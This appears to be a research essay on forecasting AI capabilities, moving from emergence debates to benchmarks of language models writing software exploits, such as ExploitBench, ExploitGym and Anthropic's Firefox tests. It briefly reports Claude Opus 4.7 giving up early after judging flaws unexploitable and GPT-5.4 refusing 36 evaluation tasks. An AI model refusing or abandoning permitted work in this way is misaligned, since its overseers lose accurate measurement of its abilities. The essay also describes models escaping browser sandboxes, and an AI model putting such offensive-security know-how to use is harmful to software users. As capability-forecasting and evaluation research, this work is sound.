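Many of the tests in these studies are multiple-choice, and scores on such tests are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent and the next most likely option 35 percent, and so answers correctly. A better model might give the right answer 45 percent but a wrong one 50 percent, and so answer incorrectly. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of all the options, not just the loss on the right answer.

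But even a perfect forecast of a multiple-choice score would be little help in predicting whether a model can write exploits. A question about computer security might ask which of four functions fails to check the length of its input. The model only has to recognize the flaw, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. When writing an exploit, the model has no list of options to choose from, and random guessing is useless. It has to find out how the program arranges its memory, work out an input that takes control of the program, get past the other defenses, and fix whatever goes wrong along the way.

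Chinchilla answered 76 percent of MMLU's computer security questions correctly in 2022, but four years later, only one of the eight public models in Lee and Brumley's test ever ran code of the attacker's choice.

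## Are sudden gains in ability real, and can they be foreseen?

Forecasts of test scores have worked when some models could already do part of the task, but a warning about a dangerous capability has to come while every model still fails. Such a warning may be possible only if the ability develops gradually while scores are still zero, so that a forecaster can try to measure its progress. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities develop this way or appear suddenly.

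### Abilities missing from smaller models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They gathered published results from several families of models and plotted scores against the computing power used in training. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance across a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it.

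| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Doing better at math problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

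The last row shows that failure at every size tested doesn't mean a larger model will also fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test at any size, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later passed the test simply by being larger.

The model size at which an ability appears can change. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had scored at about chance, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Wei and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but other researchers soon made a similar method work at 1.3 billion. A forecast that ties an ability to a model size can therefore become outdated even if no one builds a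 larger model.

### The scoring critique

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. Most arithmetic tests give a point for a completely correct answer and nothing otherwise, so a model that gets four of five digits right scores the same as one that writes gibberish.

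Schaeffer and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on two arithmetic tasks. When they scored each answer as right or wrong, the results showed the familiar jump. When they instead counted how many tokens one would have to add, remove or change to correct each answer, the same answers showed steady improvement. They also gave the models many more questions, and even the smallest models got a few answers completely right. Their earlier scores of zero were therefore partly due to the test having too few questions.

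"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported cases of sudden gains. Over 92 percent of these cases used one of two scoring rules, which gave credit only for matching the right answer exactly or for ranking the right option first. The paper also produced a jump on purpose. It took small networks that reproduced images with steadily falling error and counted an image as a success only if the error was below a cutoff. The resulting curve looked like emergence.

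Wei and colleagues found that, on six of their tasks, the probability that models gave to the right answer was already improving while the scores were still flat, but they could not use that improvement to predict when the scores would rise. Their finding partly anticipated the argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that some reported cases of emergence were mirages. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that emergence is impossible.

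### A task with ten steps

Steady progress can produce a jump in ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step fails. If the chance of success at each step is p, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Steps right on average | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 98% | 9.8 | 82% |

If a task requires ten correct steps, raising a model's success rate at each step from 60 to 90 percent makes it nearly sixty times as likely to complete the task. At 60 percent, the model would more likely than not fail all 100 tasks in a test of this kind.

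The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that success at one step does not change the chance of success at another. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same assumption and acknowledged that it is false. As a result, the formula can overestimate or underestimate how many tasks a model completes. A model that always gets nine steps right and never the tenth averages 90 percent per step but completes no tasks, while the formula gives 35 percent. A model that gets every step right on 60 percent of tasks and every step wrong on the others averages 60 percent per step and completes 60 percent of the tasks, while the formula gives less than 1 percent.

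Letting a model retry failed steps can also greatly raise its chance of completing a task. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of success at each step of a ten-step task. If it can tell when a step has failed and can attempt each step up to three times, its chance of getting past each step rises to about 94 percent, and its chance of completing the task rises from 0.6 percent to about 52 percent. The model itself hasn't improved. It has only gained a way to check its work and the ability to retry, which is roughly what a debugger and a larger computing budget provide to a model that is developing an exploit.

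### A gradual cause can have a sudden effect

The jumps can matter even if the scoring critique is right, though it is sometimes taken to mean that they don't. A bank balance with one wrong digit is still wrong, and partial success is often no more useful in an attack on software. An exploit that gets past nine of ten obstacles may do no damage. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about scoring in general, that the result people care about is often all or nothing.

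Partial success can still be useful to some attackers. An attacker who only wants to take a website offline may be satisfied with a crash, and a skilled attacker could finish an exploit that a model had nearly completed. The danger from these attackers grows more gradually than the all-or-nothing score suggests, but the danger from attackers with no skill of their own does jump suddenly.

A language model can improve steadily on an underlying measure yet suddenly become able to do a dangerous task when that measure crosses a threshold. The sudden gain is still dangerous, but tracking the steady improvement could help forecasters anticipate it. Schaeffer and colleagues gave forecasters a reason to look for such measures, but did not show that sudden gains in ability are illusory.

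### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and compared their loss with their scores on 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and math problems in English and Chinese, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The researchers also rescored the two exam tests using the probability that models gave to the right option, which can show smaller gains. That probability also stayed flat while loss was above about 2.2.

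Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that some of LaMDA's jumps disappeared when measured with the Brier score, so part of that smooth progress may have come from less confident guesses.

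Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually once a model's loss fell below 2.2. Someone who had only the models above that threshold would have seen flat scores. The result is therefore better evidence that an ability can be hard to foresee than that it arrives all at once.

Sharper jumps appear when researchers follow a single model through training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size that started from different random weights. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low for much of the training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this jump, because a probability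 can take any value between 0 and 1.

The researchers traced the jump to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 components from just after the jump into the model from just before it, the earlier model showed most of the gain. The timing of the jump depended heavily on chance. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten at the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller ones never did.

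Chance can also make the same ability look gradual or sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add and then tested on numbers longer than those in their training data. At many model sizes, training runs tended to do either well or badly, with few in between. The researchers could show either steady improvement or a sudden jump by choosing which random starts to compare across sizes. A company that trains its largest model only once sees only one of the results that chance could have produced.

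All of these runs involved small models and simple skills. Exploit development combines many skills, and the jumps in each might average out, or one missing skill might block the whole task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, concludes that the choice of scoring explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. It leaves open which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in how a model works.

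### Predictable overall, surprising in detail

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an intermediate view in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), before most of this dispute began. They argued that loss and average performance improve predictably with scale, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly without noticeably changing the average.

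One example, writing short programs, is close to the skills that exploits require. Google's models improved very little at this task while growing a hundredfold, but when they doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 percent. Another example is Gopher, which scored under 30 percent on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60 percent at 280 billion. This is weaker evidence of a sudden gain than it looks, because a gradual rise across such a wide gap in size would give the same scores.

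Ganguli and colleagues also wrote that companies can justify spending large sums on the next model because general progress is predictable. The companies may still release that model without knowing everything it can do, since they can't predict its specific abilities.

The view holds up well against later evidence, though "unpredictable" is probably too strong, because an ability that nobody could predict from model size may still be predictable from something more closely related to the ability.

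### Partial credit

The most direct way to detect progress while models still score zero on a task is to score its steps separately. Suppose three successive models succeed at 40, 50 and 60 percent of the steps in the ten-step task. Their chances of completing it are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.6 percent, so all three would probably score zero on a test with 50 such tasks. Their step scores, however, rise by 10 points with each model. If that trend continued for three more models, the last would succeed at 90 percent of the steps and complete about a third of the tasks.

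That would be ample warning, but only if the trend continued and the forecaster had listed the right steps. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models and did not forecast new ones, so their work does not show how much warning partial credit gives in practice. ExploitBench's graded scoring applies the idea to software attacks.

### Training weak models on the task

Snell and colleagues tried to make the ability appear in weaker models by fine-tuning them, which here means training them further on examples of the task. A weak model that fails when given only a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning, and with more training examples, even weaker models can succeed.

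They began with partly trained copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, nearly all of which did no better than guessing. They fine-tuned these copies on different amounts of data and fitted the results with a line that is flat at first and then bends upward:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, B is the score from guessing, and A sets how fast the score rises once the loss falls below E. So E is the point at which the ability appears. It moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

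E = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers estimated k, α and C from the fine-tuned copies. They then set D to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt to predict the loss at which an ordinary model would begin to succeed. They checked this prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. To find out how early they could have made the prediction, the researchers repeated it using only weaker models. On MMLU and a set of math problems, it still worked with models that had used about a quarter of the necessary computing power. On tests of common sense and grammar, it worked with about half. If developers double their computing power every six months, that gives roughly a year's warning for the first two tests and at most six or seven months for the others.

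The allowed error of 0.1 is large compared with that lead. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times as much computing power, or around nine months of growth at the same pace. Many of the predictions had errors well under 0.1, but the researchers compared several versions of their formula on the same four tests, so it may do worse on new ones.

Meta's Llama 2 models solved less than 0.2 percent of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test, even at 70 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues predicted that a version trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. This forecast is harder to check than their others because nobody has such a model to test.

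For exploits, the method would require many worked examples and would produce a model better at writing exploits, so a developer would have to keep both the examples and the model secure. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less when a task combines many skills, as agents' tasks do. If fine-tuning did enable a weak model to write exploits, the result would still be informative, because anyone who obtained the weak model could train it in the same way.

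### Reading an expert's solution

A model that cannot find a solution may still recognize one. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model a worked solution, written by an expert or a stronger model, and measure how well it predicts each token. For example, they record whether the actual token was among the model's five most likely choices and how uncertain the model was. They then average these measurements, sometimes giving more weight to rare words or to points where the model was uncertain. One pass through the solution produces 80 proxy measures, and the researchers select or combine the ones that best match known test results.

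They tested the method on 18 models and six hard tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. To keep the trial fair, they chose the measures using four of the tests and ranked the models on the other two. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Rankings based on loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of only 0.36. Skill at predicting a good solution was a much better guide to which model reasoned best than general skill at predicting text.

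Patel and colleagues also used copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved during its first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores on ten tests after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much training. The proxy's typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computing power, but it gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests.

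Eighteen times is much further than Snell and colleagues reached, but the task was easier because the forecast covered later stages of the same training run, not a larger model, and used fairly simple multiple-choice tests. The researchers did not try the method on agents. For those, a published exploit could serve as the expert's solution, though it would usually leave out the failed attempts.

### Forecasting tool use from other tests

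Using tools is closer to what an attacker needs. In *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues tried to predict tool use from 42 existing tests of other abilities. They gave a test more weight if its scores tended to correlate with tool-use scores across many published models. They also favored tests whose scores changed a lot with the training data but little with random variation. They then used each model's weighted average on these tests to predict its rank in tool use.

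Training models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters in six different ways gave 15 pairs to rank at each size. The table shows how many pairs were ranked wrongly on the two tool-use tests. Guessing would get about half wrong.

| Text read before the prediction | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion tokens | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 |
| 2.4 trillion tokens | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 |
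| 3.2 trillion tokens | 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| 3.6 trillion tokens | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

The method was most accurate at 3.6 trillion tokens, when pre-training was complete. The models could not yet use tools then, but only because they had not had the short fine-tuning that taught them to, so the method gave little advance notice when it was most accurate. It also predicted which model would be better but did not predict when any of them would reach a given level.

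Its comparison of perplexity with tool use is more useful here. Ranking the models by perplexity put between 6 and 10 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order, about as many as guessing would. Tests of reasoning and programming matched tool use best. LAMBADA and a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, tests of the kind on which GPT-2 set records in 2019, were among the worst. One likely reason is that most modern models do well on them, so the scores no longer separate strong models from weak ones.

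### Signs inside the model

A model's internal workings might also provide an early sign. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny models on an artificial language until they learned to continue repeated sequences. This ability depends on a component that attends to the previous token, and Howe used the formation of that component as an alarm. It went off about 975 training steps, or roughly 15 percent of the training, before the ability appeared. An alarm based on loss ranked the runs equally well but typically went off only 50 steps before.

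Howe also checked for false alarms, which the other methods here largely leave out, by training models that could never acquire the ability. There were none at first. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, which produced false alarms in all ten models that could never learn to continue a sequence. Fluency fails as a warning of exploits in much the same way. Also requiring a slight improvement at the task itself removed the false alarms. But Howe knew in advance which component to watch, and nobody has identified one for exploit development.

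### Abilities nobody thought to test

All of these methods start from an ability someone has already named. Partial credit needs a list of steps, fine-tuning needs examples, and the proxy measures need expert solutions or past results. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that people can type anything into a language model, so whole areas of ability may stay unknown until someone asks the right question. They described a fantasy game built on GPT-3 whose players found ways to make the model discuss any subject they liked.

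Even if all these methods had been available in 2019, OpenAI would have had no reason to apply them to attacks on software, which were not among its stated fears.

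## How language models came to write exploits

Language models could write short programs, as Codex did in 2021, years before they could attack software. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024), one of the first studies of models attacking real software, tested an agent based on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87 percent of them when it had the public description of each flaw, which can contain a good part of the attack, but only 7 percent without it.

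Other early evidence came from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately weakened system to retrieve hidden text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on such tasks since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginners' tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at the expert tasks 73 percent of the time. But the people who design these tasks make sure they can be solved, while many real flaws may be impossible to exploit.

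Models first became useful on widely used software by finding flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 as code reviewers, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). This changed once models could run the software they were examining, because they could then write a test for a suspected flaw and see whether the program crashed. *CyberGym* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 1,507 known flaws in this way. In the process, the agents found 10 previously unknown flaws, and a wider search of 431 projects found another 25.

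### Good at finding flaws, bad at using them

By early 2026 the gap between the two skills was very wide. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. It reported the first after twenty minutes. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

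The researchers then asked Opus 4.6 to exploit what it had found. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target computer, as an attacker would. It did this twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits were crude and worked only because the researchers had switched off some of the browser's defenses. The most important was the sandbox, which confines a web page's code so that an attacker who takes control of it cannot reach the rest of the computer.

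Ben Asher and colleagues wrote on 6 March that this gap was unlikely to last very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview shows that the company's staff had by then been using an early version of the new model for ten days, so the prediction may have been based partly on experience with it.

### 181 exploits, mostly from two flaws

When Anthropic repeated the Firefox test with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the program another 29 times, Carlini and colleagues reported in April. The system card describes a formal version of the test with 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. In each trial, the model received the crashes from all 50 groups and an assigned group to start from. If the 181 successes come from these 250 trials, as seems likely, Mythos Preview succeeded in 72 percent of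 them and gained partial control in another 12 percent.

The comparison with Opus 4.6's two successes is inexact. In the original test, the researchers asked for an exploit of each flaw in turn, whereas the formal version let a model start from one crash and switch to a more promising one. Mythos Preview switched constantly, and nearly all its successful trials ended up using the same two flaws.

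Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts, compared with 2 for Opus 4.6, mostly by using the same two flaws. Picking the weakest point takes skill, and an attacker needs only one exploit that works, but these successes show that the model was reliable, not that it could exploit a wide range of flaws. Anthropic therefore reran the test without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it used four flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

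The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when the two easiest flaws were removed. Anthropic guesses that the model identified them as promising and wasted its effort on them, since it could not turn them into exploits. A model's score can therefore depend on where it directs its effort as well as on its skill.

The formal version also left out the sandbox and other defenses, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's computer by itself. Carlini and colleagues describe another case in which Mythos Preview did get past such defenses, with a browser exploit that combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. These cases don't show how often the model would succeed. In tests by outside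 partners, the model failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Another of Anthropic's internal tests gives a better idea of the rate. The company ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of what the program does next).

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
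|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Level 5 | 0 | 10 |

Here the model had to both find and exploit a flaw in fully patched software. Minor crashes somewhat more than doubled, while complete takeovers went from none to ten. Ten in 7,000 is still a very low rate, but it would be enough for an attacker who can make 7,000 attempts.

### ExploitBench, with the defenses on

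Anthropic designed and ran all these tests itself. Two benchmarks led by university researchers appeared in May 2026. The first, Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, kept the V8 browser engine's defenses on. Each model had three attempts at each of the 41 flaws, with up to 300 rounds of thinking and acting per attempt. The table covers five of the nine models and shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage.

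| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control beyond it | Ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a second setting, the testing software nudged models that stopped early or were running out of rounds. There, Mythos Preview used 16 flaws to run the attacker's code. It had not done this with some of them in the first setting, so Cheng and colleagues give its total across both settings as 21 of 41.

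The other models do not seem to have failed for lack of time, since their attempts stalled with widely varying numbers of rounds left. The difference in spending is more serious. An average attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $204, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Opus 4.7.

The middle columns are the most useful to a forecaster because they give partial credit, which reveals progress that a count of finished exploits would miss. Several public models could already gain some control inside the sandbox on 10 or more flaws, even though they finished no exploits. But Lee and Brumley published their test five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so nobody could have used it to anticipate that model.

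All 41 flaws were already public, so a model could have been reproducing somebody else's exploit. In at least one case this is unlikely, because Mythos Preview carried out a plan of attack about which nothing had been published. Lee had discussed the plan privately with the person who wrote an existing exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next best model.

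### ExploitGym, with the defenses off

The second benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It gave agents 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 and in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, agents had a description, an input that triggered it, and two hours to turn that input into an exploit. To prove success, an agent had to retrieve a secret that only unauthorized code could reach, and a second model then checked that the agent had used the intended flaw. The researchers turned the standard defenses off for the main test, then repeated every task that an agent had solved with the defenses on.

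| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) | Solved again with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, about ten times as many as Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, which solved 15. The gain across companies was smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, solved 54, so the best result roughly tripled. If attempts that used a flaw other than the intended one are also counted, Mythos Preview reached the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210.

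The raw scores understate the models' performance because not every flaw in the benchmark could be exploited. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent could, which means Mythos Preview succeeded on 25 to 29 percent of the exploitable flaws. It also received a file of instructions that the other models did not have, though nobody has measured how much this helped.

Wang and colleagues gave both Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, up to six hours. Opus 4.6 had almost all its successes in the first 30 minutes and made virtually no progress after that, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. A two-hour limit therefore understates the gap between them.

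Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6 because it often stopped early after concluding that a flaw could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. A low score on such a test can come from a model that is weak, gives up easily or refuses to help, and only weakness would reassure someone worried about a determined attacker.

### Was Mythos Preview also much better at finding flaws?

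Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found a clear advance in exploit development, but was much less sure of one in vulnerability discovery.

At first, progress in finding vulnerabilities looks more dramatic than progress in writing exploits. Across 21 large organizations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. It credits Mythos Preview with 271 of the bugs fixed in a single version of the browser.

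But much else had changed besides the model. Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, and more searching turns up more flaws. At Mozilla, monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, before Anthropic announced the model. Mozilla credits its success mainly to more capable models and much better software for directing them, checking their findings and filtering out mistakes. It had built that software while working with Opus 4.6, which also found many unknown flaws. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. To isolate the model's contribution, someone would have to run old and new models through the same system, on the same code, with the same budget.

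The closest thing to such a comparison is CyberGym, where each model gets one try at each known flaw. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced 67 percent of the flaws and Mythos Preview 83 percent, a solid gain but far less than tenfold. CyberGym also tests something easier than discovery, since the models are told roughly what to look for.

The strongest evidence against a leap in finding flaws comes from curl, a code library that people have audited more heavily than almost any other. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier systems were already very good. That seems right, but curl is a poor test for comparing tools because so much checking may have left little to find. Epoch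 AI also mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognizing a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

Mythos Preview was better at judging its own findings. Security contractors who reviewed 198 of its reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. Epoch AI suggests that the model's skill at writing exploits helps, since a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. Having fewer false alarms may help a small team of maintainers as much as having more discoveries.

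### Restricted release and later models

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public largely because of these abilities, though its safety policy did not require it to. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it let companies and open-source projects that maintain important software use the model for defensive work only.

Similar abilities soon reached more people, at least behind safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public shortly afterward, and its filters blocked every exploit attempt when Wang and colleagues tested it with their ordinary prompts. In June Anthropic launched two versions of a successor. *Behold Mythos!* describes Claude Mythos 5 as able to crack software believed to be secure, and Claude Fable 5 as a version for general use with unusually strict limits. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Its next version, Mythos 5.1,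 did at least as well as Mythos 5 across Anthropic's own tests.

A larger advance came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5 percent, according to Fortune (2026). The benchmark went from very hard to saturated in about four months.

OpenAI also tested both models on newer V8 flaws, from June to August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces the results, in which Astra scored 39.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5 percent. The newer flaws may be harder, or the models may have learned about the older ones from public write-ups. Either way, the perfect score does not mean that Astra can exploit any V8 flaw. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 percent, compared with 30.4 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 17.5 for Mythos Preview in May, though the conditions may have differed. OpenAI measured Astra's highest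 scores with the public version's safeguards switched off.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that Astra completed 59 percent of its attempts at long simulated attacks, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and exploited a flaw in an up-to-date mobile phone that let an app change or delete text messages it had permission only to read.

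OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the highest category on its own risk scale, which none of its earlier models had reached. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this means that with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in multiple well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

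Models that anyone can download are not far behind on easier tasks. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models on requests ranging from explaining a flaw to writing a full exploit. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. The three downloadable models rarely refused anything, and they succeeded at 59 to 64 percent of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. Nearly half the tasks came from a public collection of known flaws in web software, so they are closer to the tasks in the 2024 study than to those in ExploitBench. But no company can withdraw a downloaded model or add a filter to it.

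### Did Anthropic train the model to do this?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. They call these skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." If so, a company can build a model that writes exploits without intending to.

Language models could have learned to write exploits through reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks, even if none of those tasks involved an exploit. To write an exploit, a person reads unfamiliar code, guesses what the program is doing, runs a test, works out why it failed, and tries again. A programmer fixing an ordinary bug does the same things, and the training rewards all of them.

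Small gains in each of these skills could produce a large jump in finished attacks. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. AISI cautions that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

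General ability also rose at about the same time. Anthropic combines many tests into a single index, which climbed roughly two to four times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where one places the turning point. The margin of error is wide. Still, other abilities jumped along with exploit writing, whereas a jump in exploit writing alone would have suggested special training. OpenAI's models also improved sharply over the same months, but that could be because both companies trained for security work.

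The word "explicitly" leaves open other kinds of training, however. Mythos Preview's training data included a large amount of public text from the internet, where security researchers publish a great deal. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model for exploits of known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues describe exploit writing as a mostly mechanical process of combining well-understood techniques, and say language models have encyclopedic knowledge of past bugs. So the model's training data probably covered exploits at length, even if nobody rewarded the model for writing them. The statement also does not rule out training on related tasks, such as repairing security flaws. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic does not publish its training data.

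The evidence forecasters need depends on how much of a model's ability to write exploits comes from general programming skill. If most of it does, outsiders can learn something from public coding tests. If it depends more on security training, the most important evidence is the company's training plan, which outsiders rarely see.

### Fluency or coding skill

Anthropic does not list better prose among the causes of models' ability to write exploits, and ExploitBench gives no reason to add it. All nine models in ExploitBench write fluent English, but only Mythos Preview ran the attacker's code in the main setting.

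Coding skill is a better guide than fluency because it is part of the task. But knowing only that a model can program is almost as uninformative as knowing that it can write. Every model on ExploitBench could write code that reached the faulty lines for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Even Opus 4.6, which found serious flaws in one of the world's best-tested browsers and proposed repairs for them, almost never produced an exploit. A forecaster who predicted exploits from its coding skill would have been wrong about Opus 4.6, though right about the next model.

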